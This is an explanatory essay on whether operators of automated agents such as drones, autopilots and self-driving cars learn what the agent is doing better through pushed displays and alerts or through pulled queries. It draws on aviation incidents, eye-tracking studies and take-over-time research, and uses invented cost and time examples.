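# Push versus Pull Access to an Automated Agent's Reasoning, and Intervening in Time

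## Two ways for an operator to learn what an automated agent is doing and why

An automated agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions within a task, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot or a program that rebooks freight. It usually has an operator, a person who supervises it and can step in when something goes wrong. The operator can learn what the agent is doing and why in two ways. Under push, the system provides the information without being asked, through an always-on display, a message or an alert. Under pull, the operator gets it only by asking a question or opening a log. Researchers on human-machine teams already use these terms. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* credits Barnes and colleagues (2019) with listing a "natural back and forth rhythm of pushing and pulling information" among the field's challenges.

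Suppose an operator supervises six delivery drones, and drone 4 has a faulty wind sensor. The sensor reports a strong headwind along the river, so the drone's planning software switches from the planned river route to a longer one around the hills. The air over the river is actually calm, and the longer route will drain the battery before the drone reaches its landing pad. For about six minutes after the turn, the drone still has enough charge to fly home. After that, the operator can only choose where it comes down. Those six minutes are the time budget, meaning the time between the start of a fault and the last moment when stepping in still helps.

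With a push design, the operator receives information without asking for it. Her map shows each drone's planned route, its actual track and its next few minutes of flight. When drone 4 leaves its planned route, a label beside it reads "headwind over river, detour, battery empty before arrival." If she looks at the map in time, she can see that drone 2 is crossing the same river without trouble, suspect drone 4's sensor and order drone 4 home.

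With a pull design, the map shows six moving dots, and the planned routes, battery forecasts and reasons are a click or two away. The operator has to remember where each drone should be to notice that one is in the wrong place. Then she selects it, opens its log or types a question, waits, reads the answer and decides. The answer may well be better than the label in a push design, since she can also ask which sensor the software relied on. But nothing on the map prompts her to ask, and her six minutes start when the drone turns, regardless of when she asks.

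Push can fail here too. If all six drones make small detours all day to avoid cranes, birds and gusts, each detour produces a label. When drone 4 turns, the operator may be guiding another drone down beside a school and may miss the label, which looks just like the six before it that hour.

### Supervision, awareness and workload

The operator in the example has a job that engineers call supervisory control. The machine does the moment-to-moment work, while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes how automation shifted such jobs from the hand and eye skills of manual control to mental work such as monitoring, planning and dealing with faults.

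That work depends on situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for teams of people and AI systems, takes its definition from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The drone operator reaches the lowest level when she sees the dot turn, and the middle level when she understands that the drone is avoiding a headwind that may not exist. She knows to hurry only when she reaches the highest level and foresees that the battery will run out.

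Observability is the extent to which a display lets the operator see what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, tie it to the mental work of extracting meaning from the available data. They distinguish it from data availability, which means only that the data exist somewhere in some form. The six dots have full data availability but very little observability. Woods and Sarter's test of a good display is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A system that waits for questions will struggle to pass this test, because people mostly ask about what they already have in mind.

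Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task they have just done on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Watching a display and requesting information both add to the operator's workload. A display takes her attention for as long as she watches it, while a request takes it all at once when she makes it.

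Many experiments in this field use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden experimenter drives the robot, types its replies or chooses them from a list, while the participant believes that the machine acts alone. The method lets researchers compare ways of communicating before anyone has built a machine that can manage them. It can also make both push and pull look more effective than they are, because a human wizard understands badly worded questions that a real system might misread, and has a human sense of when to speak up. The results therefore come closer to what a good system could achieve than to what an operator will get from an ordinary one.

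### Who starts the exchange, and when it comes

Much of the research literature contrasts "proactive" systems with "reactive" ones, but these terms combine two questions, whether the agent or the operator starts the exchange and whether the information comes before or after the event it concerns. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022) borrows from organisational psychology a notion of proactive behaviour as both anticipatory and self-initiated, so a proactive robot in this sense differs from a reactive one on both counts. The paper describes reactive systems as those that respond to explicit requests or external events. By that description, a drone that reports its own detour unasked, a minute after making it, is reactive, even though the operator requested nothing.

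"Reactive" also means different things in different experiments. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three robots: one helped when the user decided, one helped after detecting that the user needed it, and one helped whenever it could. The "reactive" robot was the second one, which started helping on its own. In the paper's own experiment, a "reactive" robot acts only on an explicit request.

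Keeping the questions apart gives four combinations. In the drone example the event is the turn away from the planned route.

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts (push) | A message appears: drone 4 will leave its route in two minutes to avoid a headwind. | A label beside the new track gives the headwind as the reason. |
| The operator starts (pull) | Before take-off, the operator asks what the drone will do if it meets a headwind over the river. | The operator sees the dot off course and asks why it left the route. |

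The message before the turn helps this operator most, because it gives her two more minutes to respond and lets her forbid the detour. It is also the hardest for the software to provide, because the software must choose the detour early enough to announce it. Asking before take-off requires nothing of her during the flight, but she has to think of headwinds in advance, and the answer would describe a sound response to a real headwind with no hint of the broken sensor. After the turn, the label and the answer may contain the same words, but she gets the answer later because she has to think to ask for it. A continuous display covers the whole upper row, since it shows the plan before the turn and the reason afterwards.

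"Before" and "after" are only meaningful relative to a specific event. The label appears after the turn but well before the battery runs out, so it comes too late to warn of the detour but gives early warning of the crash. Experimental findings need the same care. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) cites LeMasurier and colleagues as finding that people prefer proactive to reactive explanations of a robot's failures and judge the proactive system more trustworthy and intelligent. People might prefer these explanations because they come early, because they come unasked, or both, and the term "proactive" does not distinguish these reasons.

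### Where the concern came from

Concern about automation that doesn't report what it is doing took shape in aviation. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, in print 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that missing feedback was to blame for accidents that critics attributed to too much automation. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady by correcting more and more, until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before it recovered. On another flight, at 35,000 feet, an autopilot silently offset the growing imbalance from a fuel leak. The crew discovered the leak because the flight engineer mentioned an odd gauge reading, without yet knowing what it meant.

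Norman imagines a captain who hands the aircraft first to an autopilot and then to a human first officer. For the captain, both count as automation. The autopilot makes corrections without giving any sign, but the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman expects that a crew with such a colleague would almost certainly have caught the engine failure or the fuel leak much earlier. The remark is a simple example of push, because the first officer volunteers an observation without having to diagnose the problem.

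A third case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made nearly all his required callouts but did not realise the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered them. Norman takes the case as proof that the harm comes from a partner's silence, whether the partner is a machine or a person. The case also shows a limit of asking, since the first officer did address the captain but learned nothing from a silence he was used to. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

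The information was technically available in all of these cases. The autopilots turned the control wheel in full view of the crew. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the accident report. One informal run proves little, and the thought experiment was untested, though Norman said he planned a formal study of it. The cases do show that trained people can fail to use data that is in front of them.

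Norman criticised alarms that sound whenever a single instrument crosses a single threshold. He wanted continual feedback that informs without intruding, as talk in a good crew does. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to build this, and that existing attempts either gave too little feedback or intruded like a "back-seat driver". It is easy to write a program that watches for one known problem, such as a rising rudder correction. The unsolved problem was building a system that would recognise the next, different anomaly as worth mentioning. In a later essay about automated cars, Norman described another danger, that people who supervise automation that nearly always works become complacent. A better display would have helped the 747's crew, but it does little for an operator who has stopped looking at it.

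Woods and Sarter used surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to learn about pilots' experience with automation. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", so they plainly wanted reasons. They also complained, "Stop interrupting me while I am busy". Woods and Sarter call the typical event an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The crew usually discovers the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, when there may not be enough time to recover. They seldom discover it from the displays of the automation's state, where pilots often miss mode changes. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely where a system acts without an immediate instruction, the user has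 gaps in understanding how it works, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned these lessons into two requirements for any automated agent that works with people: observability, and directability, which is the ability to redirect the agent smoothly when the operator sees a need. Woods and Sarter had already pointed out that an operator who can tell what is wrong with the machine's solution, but can change it only by taking over completely, ends up doing the whole job by hand in a deteriorating situation. The drone operator needs a way to say "ignore the wind sensor" as much as she needs the label. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, raised the same problem with designers of AI agents, asking how to make the agents collaborative when disruptions arise.

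### The case for showing and the case for asking

In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainable AI. Transparency, in her usage, comes from a display that shows what is happening now and what is expected next, and it best supports situation awareness. Explainable AI mainly explains what has already happened, and it helps people build mental models of how a system works. On this view, the operator in the example needs the map during the six minutes, while a good account of the wind sensor's failure will help her on the next shift.

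In a report that draws heavily on Endsley's work, a National Academies committee makes the same division, which it presents as its opinion. In fast, time-constrained work, decisions will rest mainly on what the display shows in real time. Where people have time to review an explanation, it can affect the decision directly. The committee adds that extensive explanations generally cannot be given or absorbed when workload is high. This is a reason to avoid long explanations in an emergency, whether the operator or the system initiates them, but a label could still give a reason in five words. Endsley's distinction is therefore different from the one between push and pull, because a display can include reasons and a system can volunteer an explanation before anyone asks, an exception the committee itself allows.

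One argument for having the operator request information is that anything sent unrequested takes up her attention whether or not she wants it. When she asks, she gets only what she wants, when she wants it, and she can follow it up. Some AI systems explain themselves in what the National Academies, borrowing a term from Chakraborti and colleagues, call soliloquies, long accounts of an entire chain of reasoning that tell the listener more than she wants to know. The National Academies report also includes an opposing view from Miller (2021), who argues that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance in real time, so they should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The evidence on overload is mixed. The report cites one study in which information about uncertainty raised workload, and five publications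 that found no rise in perceived workload as transparency increased.

People also like to control the timing. In the three-robot comparison that *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* recounts, people collaborated best with the robot that helped whenever it could, yet most preferred to decide when it should step in. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of participants worked through an escape room with a humanoid robot that either spoke only when they addressed it or listened continuously and contributed on its own. The success rate was higher with the robot that waited, 92.86% against 71.42%, but the paper calls this difference descriptive, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The robots in both studies offered help with a task rather than reporting their own faults. People stuck on a puzzle know that they are stuck and can ask for help, whereas the operator of drone 4 does not yet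 know that anything is wrong.

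## Noticing a problem before asking about it

Several things must happen before the operator of drone 4 can ask why it left its route. The drone must deviate from what it should be doing, and the deviation must leave a trace that she could see. She must then look at the trace, compare it with what she expected, judge the difference odd and form a question. If any step fails, she asks nothing, and this happens often even when each step is fairly reliable. For example, if the drone has deviated and each of the five remaining steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, she asks in only 59% of cases.

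Each step can fail. The map may show only dots, so the software's mistaken belief in a headwind doesn't show. If the map does show some sign of it, she may be watching the drone beside the school instead. She may look at drone 4 but not remember whether it was supposed to follow the river or the hills. She may remember but think little of the change because the drones make detours all day. Or she may find the detour odd but assume an explanation, such as a crane, instead of asking.

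Jones and Endsley (1996), cited in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), found that most breakdowns of situation awareness happened when pilots had to notice and perceive something, rather than diagnose or predict.

### Where people look

The SEEV model predicts where people's eyes go in a large workspace such as a cockpit. Its name comes from four properties of each place they might look at. Salience is how strongly the place stands out from its background. Effort is the cost of moving attention there, which grows with the distance between displays. Expectancy is how likely the viewer thinks it is that something new will appear there, and the model bases it on how often the place changes. Value is the priority of the task that the place serves, multiplied by the relevance of an event there to that task. As Wickens and colleagues describe the model, the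 four contributions add up, each with its own weight, and effort counts against a place:

attraction = (w₁ × salience) − (w₂ × effort) + (w₃ × expectancy) + (w₄ × value)

The scores in this example are invented, range from 0 to 1 and all have a weight of 1. The live view of the drone beside the school stands out (0.6), takes almost no effort to reach (0.1), changes constantly (0.8) and matters a great deal (0.9), so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.2. Drone 4's log is faint (0.1), takes two clicks to reach (0.6), has never contained anything interesting (0.1) and matters just as much (0.9). It scores 0.5, so the operator will look at it far less often.

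The sum doesn't include whether drone 4 is faulty. Expectancy depends on what the operator has seen before, so the log's score stays at 0.5 when the wind sensor fails, unless the failure also changes something that stands out. By this reasoning, operators will rarely look at a fault the first time it happens.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that people miss a first surprise more often than later ones. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which pilots met an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events. When the event was visible through the window, they missed 50% of first, truly surprising events and 23% of later ones, but when it appeared on the instrument panel, they missed 41% in both cases. The researchers had not expected this and suspected that the pooled studies differed in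 other ways. The 50% figure may also be too high, because many of the studies behind it used a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the route that draws pilots' eyes down to the panel. Supervising an agent on a screen is more like reading instruments than looking out of the window, so the more secure finding for supervisors is that people often miss unexpected events, whether or not they have met one before.

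The same team extended SEEV to predict misses. In their simulation, an eye moves around a cockpit twice a second, and an event counts as missed if the eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds of its appearance. Over six conditions, with 1,000 runs each, the predicted miss rates correlated with the observed ones at 0.73. Six conditions make a small test, and the team had chosen the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best fit to these data. They then used the model to predict that a pilot flying alone while monitoring a display of nearby traffic would miss 52% of surprising events outside, and 83% if he was also dealing with an engine failure.

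Researchers often call infrequent checking of reliable machines complacency, or over-trust. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, a simulator study of professional airline pilots, cites Parasuraman and colleagues (2010) for the concern that pilots who fly with a lot of automation may monitor their instruments badly and then struggle to take over when the automation fails. Under the SEEV model, infrequent checking may instead be reasonable, because someone who has watched an agent work correctly for months has good reason to expect little from checking it and has other tasks that need attention. The danger is the same either way, but telling people to be more vigilant is unlikely to remove it.

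Vigilance is also hard to sustain. Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that performance on a sustained-attention task can decline within 15 minutes. A second observer helps less than one might expect, because both people could miss the same change. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found that when the flying pilot looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did too.

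### Looking at a fault without recognising it

An airliner's autopilot has modes that determine what it is trying to do, and short codes on the instrument panel show which mode is active. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots to see how they monitored these indications during a one-hour simulated flight. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described the set-up as the analysis was beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles with real airline checklists, while the pilot in the other seat acted as an experimenter. Air traffic control changed their runway and took them off the programmed route. At several points the researchers altered a mode indication to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

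The pilots watched basic flight parameters far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. During cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it from beginning its descent at the planned point. According to Mumaw and Billman, four of the 20 pilots made sure that the aircraft was in the correct mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the indication of the wrong mode and done nothing about it, so getting pilots to look more often could have helped at most seven.

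An aircraft in the wrong mode flies level at its cruising altitude until the descent point, as it should. Before then, the only sign of trouble was a code from which the pilot had to infer that the aircraft would not descend. Many of the pilots who didn't descend on time were surprised and couldn't explain why the aircraft hadn't descended. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens blamed the poor observability of the automation and gaps in the pilots' understanding of its modes.

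Mumaw's talk gives some reasons for those gaps. Training for the new cockpits focused on how to use the modes and covered little about why or when to use them, so pilots learned a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about what the system would do. Pilots also selected a mode on one panel but had to check a separate display to see which mode was active.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) adopts a definition of monitoring that includes not only looking but also "a cognitive comparison against the expected values, modes, and procedures." A pilot who doesn't know what the code should be at this stage of the flight has nothing to compare it with.

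Strong expectations can also keep people from noticing a problem. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999) in which almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. They also cite Spanair Flight 5022, which crashed after a visual check of the wing flaps failed to reveal that the setting was wrong.

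### Errors that look right

Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, studied when and why people ask a program to explain its conclusions. The program used stored expertise to analyse companies' finances, and the researchers recorded and analysed what users said as they worked with it. Users asked for explanations when something in the output looked anomalous to them and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in what they used them for.

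Users therefore asked for an explanation when something looked anomalous to them, whether or not it was an error. An analyst asks about a correct conclusion that surprises her, and may learn something from the answer, but she has no reason to ask about a wrong conclusion that fits her impression of the company. Suppose the program rates a firm as sound because it read last year's accounts instead of this year's. If the analyst also thinks the firm is sound, she will probably accept the rating, although a glance at the explanation would reveal the wrong date.

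That goes beyond Mao and Benbasat's finding, which concerns the requests people made, not the errors they let pass. The nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode are more direct evidence. The aircraft was flying normally, and the one sign of the error did not look like an error to them. An operator who relies on asking will tend to catch the agent's strange mistakes and miss its plausible ones. Drone 4's detour is plausible because drones avoid headwinds and a route around the hills looks sensible on a map.

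### China Airlines Flight 006

The China Airlines 747 that Norman used as an example shows how an automated agent can make a growing fault look normal. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), contains a timed record of the aircraft's movements. On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, with the autopilot flying. In turbulence, the automatic system that controlled the engines reduced power and then increased it again, but the outer right engine failed to respond. The greater thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could move the control surfaces on the wings but not the rudder, so it held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

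| Time since the engine failed to respond | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The other three engines speed up | Centred | Level |
| 1:32 | The engine loses power completely | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 2:33 | The autopilot reaches the limit of its correction | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 2:48 | The aircraft rolls slowly to the right | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 3:23 | The roll speeds up | About 22° left | 23° right |
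| 3:40 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | About 20° left | 64° right |

For more than two and a half minutes, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave the captain little reason to worry. It showed a perfectly level aircraft 15 seconds after the autopilot had reached the limit of its correction. The heading changed by only about four degrees over this period. The NTSB found that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel showed the situation getting worse. The captain did not normally check the wheel when scanning the instruments, and he did not feel it turn because his hands were not on it.

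The crew did notice the engine problem. The flight engineer told the captain, who told him to restart the engine. The captain then concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the attitude indicator showed a dangerous bank, he was watching the airspeed indicator right next to it, and he did not see the bank until he disconnected the autopilot. The first officer looked up from a radio call and told him the aircraft was banking right, but by then it was almost out of control. When the horizon line on the attitude indicators swung to vertical, the crew concluded that the instruments had failed, although the captain's, the first officer's and the standby indicator all agreed. The aircraft fell to 9,500 feet before the captain could stabilise it. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

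Norman blamed the autopilot's silence. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It noted that losing an engine at cruising altitude is not an emergency, that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights without an accident, and that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the loss of control. The captain's training called for him to disconnect the autopilot when the engine failed, which would have let him feel the growing force himself. But the NTSB also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The explanations are compatible, because the captain didn't look at the instrument he should have, and it showed almost nothing wrong for most of the available time.

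### What push removes and what it leaves

The captain's attitude indicator was a continuous display beside the instrument he was watching, yet he missed a bank of more than 45 degrees. So although people can't ask about what they haven't noticed, showing them more won't necessarily solve the problem. Push helps with some steps of the chain more than others, and its effect depends on whether the system shows its state continuously or sends an unprompted message.

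| Step | With a continuous display | With a volunteered message |
|---|---|---|
| The deviation leaves a trace | Yes, if designers chose to show the right quantity | Yes, if the software detects the deviation or routinely reports such actions |
| The operator looks | She has nothing to open, but must still look | The message must win her attention when it arrives |
| She compares it with an expectation | Easier if the plan appears beside the actual state | The message can state the difference |
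| She judges it odd | Still her job | Still her job, unless the software flags it as abnormal |
| She forms a question | Often unnecessary if the reason is visible | Often unnecessary if the message gives the reason |

In the invented SEEV example, moving drone 4's reason from a log to the map cuts the effort from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0, which is still less than half the score of the drone beside the school. Making the label flash might raise its salience from 0.1 to 0.9 and its score to 1.8. But Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that people notice an alert, because their other tasks and the surrounding display also affect whether they do. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an alarm called out "terrain,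 terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds.

A display can also draw attention away from other things. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots flying with the highway-in-the-sky display missed 55% of surprising events outside, compared with 33% without it. Operators who get used to hearing about problems may also stop looking for others. Professional pilots often miss events that their automation doesn't point out, partly because they rely on it to alert them.

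Push is most useful when the agent has information about its own effort that doesn't yet show in the outside world. On Flight 006 the control wheel reached about 20 degrees, close to the autopilot's limit, roughly 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. A spoken message then, such as "nearly out of left correction", would have reached him while the wings were still almost level and he was watching the airspeed, without his needing to suspect the autopilot first. He might still have ignored it, and somebody would have had to decide in advance that this quantity was worth announcing.

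Drone 4 is a harder case because its software cannot report a fault it hasn't detected. The only explanation it can send unprompted is a false reason for its detour, which the operator can still check against drone 2. She would get the same false reason by asking, but she would ask only if she were already suspicious of a detour that looks sensible.

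## What a request costs in time and attention

Once the operator of drone 4 becomes suspicious, getting an answer takes further work. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studies how a search-and-rescue robot should explain itself to a remote human partner. It counts at least five steps in a request for information: working out what is needed, forming the request, making it, watching for a response, and processing the answer. Receiving the right information at the right time, without having to ask, generally takes two steps: watching for new information and processing it.

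The count covers mental work but not how long it takes. The operator has to watch for and process messages under both push and pull, so the extra work of asking is deciding what to ask, wording it and sending it. After asking, she knows roughly when and where the answer will appear, while under push she has to keep watching for messages that mostly don't matter. Chiou and colleagues recognised this burden, and also saw a risk that a robot that always explained itself would make its partner too passive to ask when they needed to.

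### Fitting the steps into the time budget

An intervention succeeds only if everything leading up to it fits into the time budget:

noticing + access + understanding + action ≤ time budget

For the drone operator, noticing means seeing the label (push) or realising that a dot is in the wrong place (pull). Access covers the first four of the five steps in a request, and understanding is the fifth. Action is the order to fly home. The times below are invented. Access takes 45 seconds: 10 to decide what to ask, 10 to word the question, 15 to select the drone and type, and 10 to wait.

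| | Push (label on the map) | Pull (question to drone 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 s | 150 s |
| Access | 0 s | 45 s |
| Understanding | 30 s | 30 s |
| Action | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 110 s | 245 s |
| With a six-minute budget | 250 s to spare | 115 s to spare |
| With a three-minute budget | 70 s to spare | 65 s too late |

Both push and pull save the drone when she has six minutes. If a smaller battery halves that time to 180 seconds, pull fails first. Even an instant answer to her request would not save the drone, because noticing, understanding and acting alone take 200 seconds.

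The result depends heavily on the time in the noticing row. After a day of harmless detours, she might overlook the label for 150 seconds. Push would then also take 200 seconds and miss the three-minute limit.

Fixed times also leave out chance. Suppose noticing takes an average of 60 seconds with push and 150 with pull, and that she has the same chance of noticing in each second if she hasn't already. The chance of saving the drone is then 1 − e^(−a/m), where m is the average noticing time and a is the time left for noticing after the other steps. With six minutes, push succeeds 99% of the time and pull 83%. With three minutes, the rates are 89% and 43%. Pull's rate falls further because access, understanding and action still take 95 seconds, which leaves only 85 seconds to notice.

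### Drivers taking back control

Driving research has measured interventions on a much shorter timescale. When a self-driving system reaches its limits, the driver must take over, often after a sound, vibration or message called a take-over request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to first intervene after the request or a critical event on the road. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

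Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in which time budgets averaged 6.37 seconds and take-over times averaged 2.96 seconds. The two averages come from different sets of conditions, so the difference is only a rough guide to the spare time, but about three seconds is too little time to word a question, wait and read a reply. Any reason the driver uses therefore has to be on display already or arrive with the request.

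A request to take over is a form of push. Drivers who received one responded only 0.58 seconds sooner on average than drivers who had to react to the road alone. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, though that figure comes from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone or other device slowed responses by 1.33 seconds, and having taken over once before in the same experiment sped them up by one second. The averages leave out drivers who never reacted, so they may understate how much a request helps someone who would otherwise have missed the hazard.

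Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and settle into a driving position. The terms of the time condition are therefore not fixed. An operator with half the time will hurry, so the three-minute drone case seems slightly too pessimistic. But some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly and dangerously, braking or steering severely.

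Earlier reviewers had tried to say how much time is enough. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered less than seven seconds too little for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) thought ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to give a figure because they had only averages, and accidents depend on the slowest drivers. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency than on a road.

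### Judging automated advice in a hurry

Time pressure also affects people who don't have to look anything up. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting a program's advice. They used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Showing more of the program's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

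Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Salatino and colleagues report that participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, that time pressure affected performance with and without the aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

In these experiments, time was short for understanding the agent's reasons. A label on the drone operator's map spares her from requesting the reason, but she must still judge whether it makes sense. A display that helps her judge it, for instance by showing drone 4's wind reading beside drone 2's, would save more time than the label alone.

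### When a question is worth asking

A question can fit into the time budget and still not be worth asking. Suppose the operator sees a detour and wonders whether to look into it. Asking pays if

chance of a fault × benefit of catching it > cost of asking

The following figures are also invented. A lost drone costs $2,000, and one detour in 1,000 comes from a fault. If asking always revealed a fault in time to save the drone, asking about a detour would be worth $2 on average. Asking takes 75 seconds of her attention, 45 to access the reasoning and 30 to understand it. Those 75 seconds might be worth $1 in a quiet hour, so she should ask then, but they might be worth $10 while she is guiding a drone down beside a school, so she should not ask.

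Asking about each of 1,000 detours in busy periods would take nearly 21 hours of her attention, worth $10,000, to save one $2,000 drone. Given what she knows, she is right to skip the question each time, but this means she also doesn't ask about drone 4.

Evidence can change whether she should ask. When she is busy, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 200, which is the cost of asking divided by the benefit. If she notices drone 2 flying the same river route without trouble, she might raise her estimate for drone 4 to 1 in 50. The question is then worth $40 and she should ask at once, even beside the school. But evidence takes time to arrive, and asking has no benefit once the time budget runs out. With the times in the table, a question she begins more than 265 seconds after the turn is too late to bring the drone home. With the three-minute budget, the limit is 85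 seconds.

The simple formula overstates the benefit of asking in one respect. Drone 4 would answer with its false reason, so the real benefit is less than $2,000 times the chance of a fault.

A label makes each check cheaper. If a glance at it takes 1.5 seconds, it costs 20 cents even in her busiest moments, and 1,000 glances take 25 minutes. She then has time to look at every detour and spend longer on the few that seem odd. The advantage shrinks if the label is a paragraph long.

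In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues point out that operators can strategically check automated advice less to manage their workload. Their participants, who also assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions, checked the advice more often on high-risk missions and rejected wrong advice more successfully there, but their workload was higher. They accepted this extra work when more was at stake, as the formula predicts.

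### Small costs change what people look up

Operators seldom do this calculation consciously. Gray and Fu (2004) argue in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior* that people settle on the least effortful way to get information without deliberating, since deliberating would take longer than the action itself. They estimated that glancing at a known place on a screen takes about half a second, while moving a mouse and clicking to uncover the same information takes 1 to 1.5 seconds. Recalling something only weakly remembered takes half a second to a second. A click is therefore slow enough that people may rely on an unreliable memory instead.

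To test this, they had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see each show's times, day and channel throughout. For a second group, grey boxes covered these details until the student clicked on them. A third group had to memorise the details and pass a test before starting. Every student programmed each show repeatedly until they got it right twice in a row, so mistakes made the experiment longer.

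The students who had memorised the details needed the fewest attempts. Those with grey boxes needed the most, although they could have clicked at any time to see the right answer. The results show that both the grey-box group and the group with everything in view relied on faulty memories while the correct information was available. The difference in attempts between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that hiding the details caused more errors.

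Students with grey boxes uncovered a detail only 1.31 times per correct attempt, usually just before entering it, and almost never checked an entry afterwards. In a second experiment with an eye tracker, eight students with the details in view looked at them 4.3 times as often. These figures come from separate experiments, and the second was very small, but the direction of the difference fits the prediction. Gray, Sims and colleagues later developed the idea, in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, that people divide their effort between looking, acting and remembering according to how much time each saves.

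The extra effort in these tasks took about a second. Gray and Fu note that an operator in a process-control room may have to get up and cross the room to read a display, and they expect people to rely on memory even more when checking takes more effort. Similarly, the drone operator might think "the hills route, that's probably today's plan" and leave the flight plan unopened.

Making information a little harder to reach can help people remember it. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, had 48 students copy patterns of ten coloured blocks. The pattern was either always visible, hidden until the student moved the mouse over it, or hidden for a further second after that. In a surprise test, students remembered more blocks the harder the pattern had been to see. In two further experiments, making the pattern harder to see helped people resume the task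 after an interruption, though mainly by slowing them down. An operator who has had to look up each drone's planned route may likewise know the routes better than one who could always see them. However, the patterns stayed the same, while a drone's battery and wind readings change, so remembering a reading from five minutes ago could mislead her.

### Leaving one task to ask about another

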